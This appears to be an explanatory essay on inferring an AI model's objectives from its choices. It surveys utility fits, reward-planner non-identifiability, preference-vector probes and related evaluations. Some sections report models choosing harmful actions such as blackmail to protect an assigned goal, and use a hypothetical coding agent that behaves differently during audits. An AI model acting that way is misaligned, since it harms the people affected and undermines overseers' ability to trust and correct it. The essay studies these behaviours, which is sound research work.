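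An inconsistency that remains after averaging is not noise in any useful sense. The gap between a model's two estimates for the same pair of hotels would persist after a thousand repetitions, and a developer could predict its direction from earlier answers. The same is true of a model that reliably favours the first option.

The word "noise" is adequate when the departures average out, nothing the evaluator has recorded predicts them, and a single ranking fits what remains. Qwen 3.6 35B's comparisons of city populations come close to this standard, with tiny violations and nearly all the weight on one ranking. OLMo 3 7B's choices in the Moral Machine fall far short of it, even if the random letters account for part of the violations.

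How closely a system must meet the standard depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A single utility function with independent errors may be good enough when two options are far apart in value. It could fail badly on the choice between two hotels or two pedestrians, where the answer may depend on structure that the function misses.

Ruling out independent noise also doesn't show which other account is right. A mixture of rankings predicts some of the models' choices better than a single ranking, but it can't explain why estimates change with the form of the question. In the case of Denver, its components reflect confusion about a fact. Recording the form of the question would capture the change in estimates, but not the variation that remains when the prompt stays the same. An evaluator of the coding agent would therefore need to record the circumstances of every choice and repeat each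 question often enough to see what variation is left. If the remaining choices still fit no single ranking, she should not yet call them noise.

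## Can behaviour single out one objective?

Even if the evaluator can predict what the coding agent will do in any situation, she may still not know what it is trying to bring about, because more than one objective could fit everything it does. In that case, the four accounts might be different descriptions of the same behaviour, with no fact that makes one of them right and the others wrong.

### A utility function for any behaviour

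The stamp collector who paid to trade in a cycle made a mistake only if she cares about nothing except her stamps and her money. She might have enjoyed the trading. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home. This can look like a money pump, because she ends up where she started with less money, but she wanted to spend some time in Paris and come back.

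The same move works for any behaviour. Let h be the entire history of the world up to a decision, let a be a possible action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system in fact takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system gets the maximum at every step, so it maximises U perfectly. This is true of the coding agent, an agent that follows the cycle on every trial, and a creature that lies on the ground twitching.

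The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this construction to criticise Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent. Some people had inferred from that argument that advanced AI would pursue goals, and would be dangerous if its goals differed from ours. As Grace reconstructs it, Shah's objection is that every observable sequence of behaviour, including many harmless ones, maximises some utility function. We therefore cannot predict what a system will do if we know only that it maximises a utility function. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that Shah was broadly correct, although its author considered the issue more complex and later lost confidence in the two definitions the post relied on.

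The claim "this system maximises a utility function" has content only if the evaluator limits what the utilities can depend on. Mazeika and colleagues required each of their 500 outcomes to keep the same utility in every pair it appeared in, so the fit could have failed.

Grace replies to Shah that coherence can matter without ruling any behaviour out, because it can still make some behaviour more likely. She also argues that whether a system is coherent depends on its internal state as well as on what it does. She imagines an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 version with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. If the program has internal preferences for a better membership and for saving money, but weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards,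 even though an observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence. The program, or its makers, would then have a reason to correct the inconsistency.

For example, two couples may be sitting in parked cars, one happy to stay there and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are doing the same thing, but the second will probably drive off once the couple in it settle their argument.

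Grace expects such corrections to leave a system pursuing roughly what it pursued before, with less conflict. For example, a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of trades. Grace admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent.

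Her reply is a good answer to the claim that coherence has no consequences, but it doesn't restore the inference from behaviour to objective, because it depends on the two cars being indistinguishable from outside. Some systems that look inconsistent also face no pressure towards coherence. Grace grants that a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days has nothing to correct. The coding agent may be like this. If it has a separate objective for audits, nothing inside it pushes its rankings to converge, but if it has one objective that audits disturb, they may converge over time. Either way, its developers could still want to change it, just as someone who refuses to give thirteen blue balls for a red one would object to an assistant that gives fifteen because it is Tuesday.

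### Separating the reward from the planner

Limiting the utilities to ordinary options removes the trivial solution over histories, but the observer still faces the harder problem of inferring both what an imperfect agent wants and how well it pursues it, since its behaviour depends on both. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone.

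Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent with three objects. Its policy π gives the action it takes in each state. A reward function R assigns every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's competence, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function explain the agent if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer would teach her nothing new.

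For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it is given. Behaviour alone therefore leaves the objective open, as three explanations of the coding agent's behaviour under a deadline show.

| Reward for finish, ask, report | Planner | Response chosen | What someone trying to help the agent should do |
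|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, −1 | Takes the highest reward | Finish | Help it finish |
| −1, 0, 1 | Takes the lowest reward | Finish | Get it to report instead |
| 0, 0, 0 | Ignores rewards and follows a fixed list of responses | Finish | Nothing, since no outcome is better for it |

The same three explanations apply in the other contexts and for every pair of responses. In general, if a rational planner with reward R fits a policy, an anti-rational planner with reward −R fits it equally well.

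This ambiguity is more serious than the one between an agent that cares a great deal and an agent that makes few errors. Fixing a scale by convention settles that one, because the choice of scale never changes which option the agent prefers. Here the possible rewards include exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how badly a helper could do without knowing which reward is correct. Regret is the difference between the most reward the helper could have obtained and the reward it did obtain. For any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function that makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

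### Why simplicity does not choose between them

The explanation that a system is anti-rational and wants the opposite of everything it achieves seems contrived. Scientists usually reject contrived explanations by preferring simple ones, so Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a preference for simplicity would help. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

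Suppose the shortest program for an agent's policy is 10,000 bits long, and the instruction "apply this planner to this reward" takes at most 50 bits. Adding that instruction to any planner and reward that explain the agent gives a program for its policy, so the planner and reward must together take at least 9,950 bits. The observer can build the reward-ignoring explanation by taking the 10,000-bit program and adding an instruction to disregard the reward. If that instruction also takes 50 bits, the explanation is at most 100 bits longer than the simplest one possible. She can build another near-minimal explanation by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does and adding a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. The anti-rational explanation needs only two extra minus signs.

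The numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds in any programming language that can express these simple operations briefly. Someone could design a language that expresses the correct explanation in a single character, but they would have to know that explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

They also conjecture that a sensible explanation of a human being is probably much more complex than these degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also contain many choices that the behaviour doesn't settle, since judgements about what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person. The result about opposites doesn't depend on this conjecture, because a sensible explanation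 is about as complex as its negative, however complex the two are.

The same ambiguity arises in physics, but physicists can resolve it by experiment. A program that predicts the path of a falling ball can consist of a law of gravity and a starting height, or of a "law" that has the height built in and ignores whatever height it is given. Dropping the ball from a different height shows which is right. The equivalent experiment on an agent would be to change its reward, leave its planner alone and see whether its behaviour changed. Even a complete record of the unaltered agent's behaviour doesn't contain the result of that experiment.

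### Translating one account into another

An evaluator can also often convert one account of inconsistent choice into another without changing any prediction about the data she has.

| Starting description | Conversion | Resulting description | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One objective for each context | Treat each response in each context as a separate option | One utility function over nine options | Adds comparisons between contexts that no trial has tested |
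| One objective for each context | Stop recording the context | A mixture of rankings | Loses the ability to say which ranking comes next |
| A mixture of rankings | Average each option's utilities and call the rest noise | One utility function with correlated noise | Moves information about preferences into the noise |
| One objective and a planner that fails in some contexts | Treat what the agent does in those contexts as what it wants there | One objective for each context | Removes the errors |

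A hidden context can produce a mixture of rankings. Suppose that 50% of the coding agent's trials have a deadline, 30% involve an unfamiliar system and 20% take place during an audit, with the same proportions for every pair of responses. The agent prefers finish to ask under deadlines and during audits, so an observer who can't see the context finds finish chosen over ask 70% of the time. The observer also finds ask chosen over report 80% of the time and report chosen over finish 50% of the time. The rates would be exactly the same if an internal lottery, rather than the external context, selected among the three rankings with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

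The translation fails if the contexts are distributed unevenly across the pairs. Suppose the agent chooses between finish and ask only under deadlines or during audits, between ask and report only under deadlines or on unfamiliar systems, and between report and finish only on unfamiliar systems or during audits. It will then follow the cycle on every trial, so the three choice probabilities will add up to 3, while under a mixture of rankings their sum can't exceed 2. An observer who knew nothing about the contexts would correctly reject a mixture with fixed weights, even though the agent has a consistent ranking in every context.

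The last row of the table comes from a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss in an appendix. A person acts normally in one set of circumstances but, after manipulation, pursues whatever the manipulator chose. An observer can say that the person is always rational and wants different things after manipulation, or that the person wants the same things throughout and manipulation overrides their ability to act on them. Both descriptions predict every action. Similarly, either the coding agent wants to report during audits, or it always wants to finish and the audit stops it from acting on that.

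Shards and the intentional stance can describe the same choices just as easily. An evaluator can assign the coding agent three shards, one for each ranking, and give each shard all the weight in its own context. An interpretationist can accept any of these descriptions as a real pattern if it compresses the record. So an evaluator who treats the accounts only as summaries of a fixed record has little reason to call them rivals. They become rivals when she restricts what each may assume, or treats them as claims about the mechanism that produces the choices. For instance, the results of Chawla and colleagues count against a single ranking with independent noise, but not against a single average utility function with unrestricted noise.

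### Three ways to break the tie

Despite these results, people constantly judge what others want and where they went wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational that people could not have learned from observation alone. Evaluators of an AI system could agree on some assumptions before collecting data. They might stipulate that the coding agent's reward can depend on the response and the context but not on which pair is on offer, and that its planner usually takes the higher reward. These assumptions would exclude the anti-rational planner, the reward-ignoring planner and the utility function over whole histories.

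The conclusion then holds only relative to those assumptions, as Rajcic and Søgaard would insist, and assumptions that work for people may not work for AI systems. Someone who sees a stranger pull her hand off a hot stove can assume that she dislikes pain, because the observer dislikes it too. The observer has no comparable starting point for a network trained on many tasks with different rewards.

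The evaluator could also try to break the tie by intervening. If she announces an audit and changes nothing else, she can find out whether the audit causes the agent to report. This is useful in practice because nobody knows a system's whole policy. However, it only reveals more of the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies even to a complete policy. Altering the system itself can provide evidence beyond the policy. If she changed an internal quantity that she suspected of representing reward, and the agent's choices changed accordingly, she could reject the explanation in which that quantity played no part. She still couldn't tell R with a rational planner from −R with an anti-rational one, because any change to R also changes −R.

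The remaining evidence is about how the system reaches its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob is betting as if he has it. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and expect to win because her hand is so strong. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and expect to lose because he is so confident. The two rewards are exact opposites, and both explain the call.

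If Alice were a program, an observer could read her code. The program might estimate its chance of winning from the cards and call when that chance is above a half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when it is below a half. The code would show which objective she had if the observer knew that a variable named "chance of winning" represented the chance of winning. A neural network has no variable names, so an observer has to work out what each internal quantity represents.

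*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that such evidence becomes more important as systems grow more capable, since a system with the wrong objective may behave well because doing so is useful to it. It also cautions that the evidence for deliberate scheming is currently limited, often anecdotal, and hard to interpret without clear hypotheses and controls.

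### A preference vector inside two language models

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal quantity that represents how much a model favours a task, and tested whether it stays the same when the model adopts a different persona. They studied two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B.

The researchers assembled 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They showed each model pairs of tasks, let it choose which to complete, and used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit a utility to each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the model's internal activations just after it read the task. They call the probe's weights the preference vector. They fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks, tuned it on another 1,000, and tested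 it on the last 1,000 using a separate set of choices.

| Measure | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3.5 122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between probe score and fitted utility on new tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| The same, on topics left out of training | 0.834 | 0.872 |
| Gap between scores for true and false statements, in standard deviations | 1.9 | 1.27 |
| Change in the rate of choosing a task when researchers steer with the vector | 0.94 | 0.06 |

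Accurate predictions don't by themselves show that the vector represents value. If a model likes coding and dislikes harmful requests, a probe could predict its utilities by recognising the topic. Gilg and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on the output of a separate program that encodes the content of texts. Their probes of the two models' internal states predicted utilities better than this second probe did, especially on unfamiliar topics.

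They also kept the task the same and changed the prompt. When they told a model that it adored or hated cheese, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. In another test, they changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or hated a particular subject. Out of 50 tasks, the score for the task on that subject changed most between the two versions in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

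The researchers paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics, supplied a reply that carried out each task, and read the probe's score at the end of the reply. Under Gemma's default Assistant persona, harmful tasks scored an average of 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. Under an evil persona who takes pleasure in cruelty, they scored 1.15 points higher. The probe trained on text content scored harmful tasks lower under both personas, by 3.23 points for the Assistant and 1.01 for the evil persona.

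This reversal is good evidence that the preference vector tracks more than the content of the task, but it did not occur in every setting. On Qwen, and on Gemma when the researchers read the score before the reply, the gap shrank without changing sign. The comparison probe is also an imperfect control, because it was trained on the same utilities and did reverse its scores for true and false statements when the prompt instructed the model to lie.

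### Steering the choice

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues changed Gemma's internal state as it read two tasks. They added a multiple of the vector to the part of the state for one task and subtracted it from the part for the other. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time under the strongest push against it and about 99% of the time under the strongest push in its favour. A random vector of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, so these two figures are exploratory, but an effect this large is unlikely to be an artefact of that choice.

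The same method barely worked on Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities more accurately. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's design may require a different steering method. So far, the evidence that the vector influences choice applies only to Gemma.

Gemma also does not need the vector to choose. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the internal state, the model made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction disturbed its choices more. Gemma's preferences therefore seem to be spread over several parts of its internal state, any of which might influence its choices. The researchers claim only to have found one direction that represents preference and can control it.

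### What the personas share

Gilg and colleagues then compared the Assistant with six other personas on Gemma: the evil character, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. They fitted a separate set of utilities to each persona.

The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's. If the probe trained on the Assistant had learned only what the Assistant likes, it should have predicted the evil persona's preferences no better than the Assistant's own utilities do. But its predictions from Gemma's internal state under the evil persona had a correlation of +0.243 with that persona's utilities. A probe trained on any one of the seven personas predicted the utilities of each of the other six better than the training persona's own utilities did.

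The transfer is partial. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's utilities. The average correlation across all pairs of different personas was about 0.44, which accounts for about 19%. Steering had a more uniform effect. Across six personas, steering with the Assistant's vector raised the rate at which the model chose a task from about 5% to about 95% on average. The vector could make the evil persona pick a helpful task, so it wasn't simply strengthening obedience to the persona's description.

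Gilg and colleagues also looked for a set of preferences that stays the same under every persona, as one might expect if a single underlying agent plays them all. They examined the errors that a probe trained on one persona made when applied to another. If every persona had the Assistant's preferences underneath, the errors should lean towards those preferences, but they leaned mainly towards those of the persona the probe was trained on. After they allowed for this, the Assistant's preferences explained the errors no better than those of several other personas.

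This counts against the view that a hidden Assistant lies beneath every character. It is weaker evidence against the network having alien goals of its own, since such goals might not resemble those of any of the seven personas, or might not affect choices between everyday tasks.

Most of these personas also came from prompts. When the researchers instead trained Qwen to be a sadist, transfer almost vanished, with a correlation of −0.10 from the Assistant to the sadist and +0.05 in the other direction. Yet a probe transferred to characters that other researchers had trained into the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments don't show whether this difference arose because larger models keep their personas' preferences more separate, as Gilg and colleagues suggest, or because the sadist's training changed the network more deeply.

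### A shared scale without a shared objective

The Gemma result favours context-indexed objectives, with the persona as the context. No single ranking of tasks describes both the Assistant and the evil persona. The difference isn't noise, because a prompt produces it and the probe can detect it. For a given persona, though, one utility function with a noise term predicts choices well. The evaluator can therefore use that model for each persona without believing that it describes the whole network.

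The evidence that personas form a coalition of subagents is mixed. If each persona had entirely separate machinery for valuing tasks, a probe trained on one should fail on the others, as it did with the fine-tuned sadist. Gemma's prompted personas, however, share some of that machinery. An interpretationist can attribute preferences to the Assistant without this evidence, but can use it to explain why the attribution stops working when the persona changes.

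A defender of a single objective might point to the shared vector and say that the network has one system of values after all. That would confuse a scale with what is measured on it. Two critics can both award films one to five stars and disagree about every film. To predict their ratings, a reader has to know the critics' tastes, and the fact that both use stars is no help. In the same way, the probe calculates

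score(task, persona) = w · x(task, persona) + b,

where w is the preference vector, b is a constant and x is the network's internal state. The vector w is the same for every persona, but x changes with the persona, and so does the ranking that results. Suppose that writing a threat scores −2 for the Assistant and 1 for the evil persona, while explaining photosynthesis scores 1 for the Assistant and −1 for the evil persona. Both use the same scale, and they want opposite things.

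In an open-ended steering test, Gilg and colleagues pushed Gemma along the vector while it answered questions about itself as the evil persona, and a blind judge's average rating of its evilness rose from 3.14 to 4.9. The same push changed the Assistant's behaviour in other ways but left its evilness rating at the bottom of the scale. If the vector stood for cruelty itself, strengthening it should have raised the Assistant's rating too.

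Even for one persona, a high score doesn't establish what the model is trying to bring about. The model might favour doing the task, expect the user to approve, or be responding to something in the prompt that made the task stand out. Gilg and colleagues give evidence against simple obedience to a persona prompt, but accept that they haven't excluded every explanation based on instructions or salience. Their models also made a single choice between two tasks, whereas an objective in the fuller sense would have to guide many different actions towards the same result, as the commuter's did when her bus was cancelled.

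## Which attributions predict new behaviour

Even when choices and measurements inside a network leave several objectives standing, an evaluator can ask which of them helps her predict choices she hasn't seen. The answer depends on what is new about those choices. For the coding agent, it could be any of four things:

- The pair of options. During audits, the evaluator has seen the agent choose report over finish and finish over ask, and she wants to predict its choice between report and ask.
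- The mix of contexts. Deadlines, unfamiliar systems and audits still occur, but in different proportions.
- The context. The agent meets an obstacle during a night-time outage, when the user is asleep.
- The kind of option. The agent can now also hand the task to another AI system.

| Account | What the evaluator must know beforehand | New pairs | Changed mix | Unfamiliar context | New kind of option |
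|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One utility function plus noise | A utility for each option | Predicts them | May fail until refitted | Predicts the usual ranking | Needs utilities based on features that old and new options share |
| Coalition | The members' utilities or rankings, and their weights | Predicts them | Needs the new weights | Needs a rule linking the situation to the weights | Needs each member's value for the new option |
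| Context-indexed objectives | A ranking for each context, and the context of each case | Predicts them within a context | Predicts it exactly | Makes no prediction | Needs shared features, valued separately in each context |
| Intentional stance | A general objective, and the system's beliefs about its situation | Predicts them | Predicts it if the beliefs are right | Can make a prediction | Can make a prediction from the option's likely results |

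An evaluator who takes the intentional stance can make a prediction in every case, but it may be vague. If the agent wants to please the user, it might finish during the outage so that the user wakes to a working system, or it might stop and report because nobody has approved the risk. To choose between these predictions, the evaluator must also say what the agent believes the user would want. A single utility function predicts the same definite choice in every context. That prediction is easier to test, but it may well be wrong.

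### When deadlines become common

Suppose the three contexts used to be equally common. A busy season then raises deadlines to 80% of cases, leaving 10% each for unfamiliar systems and audits. The agent's ranking within each context stays the same, but it now chooses finish over ask in 90% of cases, ask over report in 90%, and report over finish in 20%.

The equal mixture of rankings still predicts two thirds for each of these. On report against finish, its average loss is

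−(0.2 ln ⅔ + 0.8 ln ⅓) = 0.960 nats,

which is worse than the 0.693 from tossing a coin. The table compares this with other models, assuming that each pair comes up equally often.

| Model | Finish against ask | Ask against report | Report against finish | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old single utility function (Bradley-Terry) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Old equal mixture | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.960 | 0.637 |
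| Refitted single utility function | 0.377 | 0.377 | 0.578 | 0.444 |
| Refitted mixture | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.500 | 0.384 |
| One ranking per context, with the context observed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change leaves the old mixture's average loss at 0.637. The three rates add up to 2 in any mix of the agent's three rankings, so the improvement on two pairs cancels the deterioration on the third. An evaluator who monitored only the average would not notice that one of her predictions had become badly wrong.

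The single utility function originally gave all three responses the same utility. Once refitted, it ranks finish first, ask second and report last, with adjacent responses about 1.25 apart. A developer comparing the two fits might conclude that the agent had developed a preference for finishing tasks, when only its workload had changed. The new fit also predicts that the agent will choose finish over report 92% of the time, when the true rate is 80%.

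The evaluator can recover the correct weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 by refitting the mixture, but she needs a new set of choices to refit it. If she has a ranking for each context, she needs no new choices. She can predict every choice if she can observe the context. If she knows only the new proportions, she can still calculate the rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 before the busy season begins. But she can't predict choices during the outage unless she has a rule that assigns it to one of the three known contexts.

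### Stronger and weaker versions of the same option

Most published accuracy figures are for new pairs of options in a familiar context, where a fitted utility function predicts choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports that utility functions fitted to seven models in four subject areas predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and that the least accurate of the 28 fits predicted 88.9%. The evaluator has already seen both options in other pairs, so she needs only their places in the ranking to predict the choice.

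Predicting choices about an altered option is harder. If a model chooses a mediocre generator over some alternative, it should also choose an excellent one over that alternative. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested predictions of this kind on statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list. For each statement, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions, making a "ladder" of seven tiers. They kept 100 ladders whose order GPT-5.5 had confirmed.

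The researchers then compared every tier with the same 30 outside statements, asking each question ten times in each order. This gave seven win rates for each ladder and outside statement. They counted the model as coherent on those seven if the win rate never fell from one tier to the next.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the sets passed. The models usually ranked the tiers correctly, choosing the higher one in 97.3% of direct comparisons within a ladder. But a model might choose tier 5 over tier 4, yet choose tier 4 over an outside statement more often than it chose tier 5 over the same statement.

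The test is strict because one small dip among seven rates counts as a failure, just as a complete reversal does. With 20 trials at each tier, a chooser with independent noise and true win rates of 50% at one tier and 55% at the next will score lower at the higher tier about a third of the time. Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0, which removes much of this variation, so chance is unlikely to explain all the failures.

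A less strict test gave a better result. The researchers fitted a regression to 80% of the comparisons, using the tier and the identity of the outside statement to predict the model's choice. On the remaining 20%, they measured the AUC, the probability that the regression ranks a randomly chosen "yes" above a randomly chosen "no". The AUC averaged 91.8%, against 66.4% after they shuffled the tier labels, so the tiers do help to predict choices. However, the ladders and outside statements in the held-out comparisons also appeared in the data used to fit the regression, so this is another test of new pairs of familiar items.

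Ajayi and colleagues also compared the effects of reasoning and scale. The table shows the six models they tested both with and without reasoning before the answer. A "clear trend" means that the model's choices rose or fell systematically with the tier, according to a statistical test.

| Model | Never dips, reasoning off | Never dips, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
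|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. The smallest model with reasoning passed more often than the largest without it, and the middle-sized model did better than the largest both with and without reasoning. This counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. The evidence for reasoning is weaker outside that family, where reasoning made two models slightly more coherent and GLM-4.5 less coherent.

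Reasoning also made clear trends less common in all six models. A model that chooses the outside statement at every tier produces a flat line, which never dips. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models responding less to the tier rather than more consistently. That needn't be a fault, since no improvement to a generator should outweigh a human life, but it makes the pass rate a poor measure of how well an evaluator could predict the effect of changing an option.

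Ajayi and colleagues found large differences between subjects. With reasoning on, the pass rate averaged 89% across the four ladders on life and species and 39% across the three on personal freedom. With so few ladders, these averages are weak evidence about the subjects themselves.

### Choosing between a goal and a harm

A utility function can apply to new options if it values them by features they share with old ones. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested such a function on situations resembling well-known safety evaluations, in which an AI system can keep its assigned goal only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts and studied one open-weight language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

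They began by asking Qwen which of two goals would be worse to lose, and separately which of two harms would be more severe. From the answers they fitted a Bradley-Terry scale of importance for the goals and another of severity for the harms. No question at this stage set a goal against a harm. They then tried to predict the model's choice in each conflict with the formula

log-odds of choosing harm ≈ α + β₁ × importance of the goal − β₂ × severity of the harm.

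They estimated the three constants from some of the conflicts and tested the formula on the rest.

| What the researchers held out | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Individual conflicts | 55.8% |
| Every conflict involving one goal | 54.4% |
| Every conflict involving one harm | 55.7% |

The formula predicted conflicts involving a goal absent from the fitted conflicts almost as well as it predicted new combinations of familiar goals and harms. An evaluator must first place the new goal on the importance scale by comparing it with other goals, but she doesn't have to see how the model trades it against any harm. Goals alone explained 23.4% of the variation in held-out conflicts and harms alone explained 30.2%, so the prediction needs both.

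Giving every goal and harm a separate adjustable effect raised the figure for individual conflicts to 81.0%. That version can't make predictions about a new goal, because it learns each goal's effect only from conflicts involving that goal. The gap between 55.8% and 81.0% shows that importance and severity leave out much of how particular goals and harms affect this model.

### The same conflict in another setting

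Jaipersaud and Creager next changed the setting. They wrote fictional scenarios around 94 of the conflicts and again made Qwen choose between two labels. The log-odds in the scenario were roughly

−7.53 + 1.10 × log-odds in the short question.

If the model chose harm 99.3% of the time in the short question (log-odds of 5), this line predicts that it would choose harm 12% of the time in the scenario. The short questions predicted the order of the conflicts better than the rates, with a rank correlation of 0.69. An evaluator could use the short questions to guess which conflicts were most likely to lead to harm, but not how often harm would occur.

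The form of the answer also mattered. The researchers kept the conflicts the same and recorded how often the model chose or carried out the harmful action.

| Setting | Harmful choices or actions |
|---|---|
| Scenario, choice between two labels | 37.5% |
| Scenario, answer in free text | 47.8% |
| Scenario, answer by calling a software tool | 73.8% |
| Simulated mailbox, with the facts and harmful action stated | 45.3% |
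| Simulated mailbox, with the facts stated but the action left to infer | 25.4% |
| Simulated mailbox, with the facts left to find | 2.8% |

The last figure, 2.8%, is low largely because in 84% of those runs the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it. In the rest, it chose harm about one time in six. A developer who inferred a strong aversion to harm from the 2.8% would be mistaking a failure to reach the decision for refusal. A more capable system might find the facts more often, and we can't tell from this experiment what it would then do.

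In a further test, the researchers inserted one of the two answer labels into the record of Qwen's earlier reply and asked it to act. The model took the harmful action 98.1% of the time after the harmful label and 3.4% after the refusal label. The stated choice therefore predicted the next action well, but that action was a single tool call in the same short exchange. The mailbox findings are better evidence of how well an attribution predicts behaviour in new situations, though they concern one fairly small model.

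### From questionnaires to games

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, asked whether a utility function fitted to a model's questionnaire answers predicts how it plays a game. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B fifteen sets of choices that measure concern for other people and the environment, some taken from economics and psychology and others designed by the researchers. The models also played three games with a scripted partner, in which they contributed to a public good, contributed to prevent a shared loss, or drew on a resource that could run out.

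One formula covers all these settings:

U = { m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE } / 10,

where X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's, and E measures the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e express how much the model cares about money, inequality and the environment, and a is the share of its concern for money that goes to the partner. Abels and colleagues allowed for several kinds of error in the games, including ignoring later rounds, repeating the previous move and occasionally choosing at random.

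Without a persona, all three models appeared generous in the questionnaire, where a was about one half, but in every game a was close to zero. Suppose each token a player contributes to the public good returns 0.4 tokens to the player and gives the partner 0.8, so contributing costs the player a net 0.6 tokens. If only money matters, a model should contribute when a is one half, because the partner's gain outweighs that cost, and keep the token when a is zero.

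The researchers then used the questionnaire fits to predict the last round of each game, where short-sighted planning couldn't explain any prediction errors because no later round remained. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than the fits predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they left their partners with little.

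Abels and colleagues report that a fit to one game kept some predictive value in the others. The boundary that matters for prediction may therefore lie between answering a questionnaire and playing a game, which fits the account of context-indexed objectives. But the games also differ from one another. When the researchers told the models to care only about the environment, the fitted weight on the environment should have been 1. It averaged 0.985 in the game about preventing a loss, 0.879 in the public goods game, and 0.423 in the game about a shared resource. Someone who knew the persona's instructions would have predicted behaviour in the first two games much better than in the third.

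### From choices to effort

A stronger test of a goal is whether the system will work for it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. Each model was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won a competition. One version of the prompt named an outcome that the model's fitted utilities ranked high, and the other named one they ranked low. Three other models, which were not told about the sponsor, then judged which text was better.

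| Contrast | Win rate of the first version, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against no such urging | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit from the preferred outcome. The models could have written better, since urging them to do so improved their writing. So the fitted utilities predicted the models' choices well but barely predicted their effort.

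The result shows only that these preferences don't predict the quality of the models' work. The models could still have preferences, just as a good translator could work equally hard for every client, whatever she thinks of their causes. Stated consequences can also matter, since the models wrote worse when the outcome was harmful. The researchers chose the harmful outcomes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, and did not fit utilities to them. The gap in utility between harmful and ordinary outcomes may have been much larger than the gaps among ordinary outcomes, or the harmful outcomes may have triggered a learned reluctance that has little to do with a ranking.

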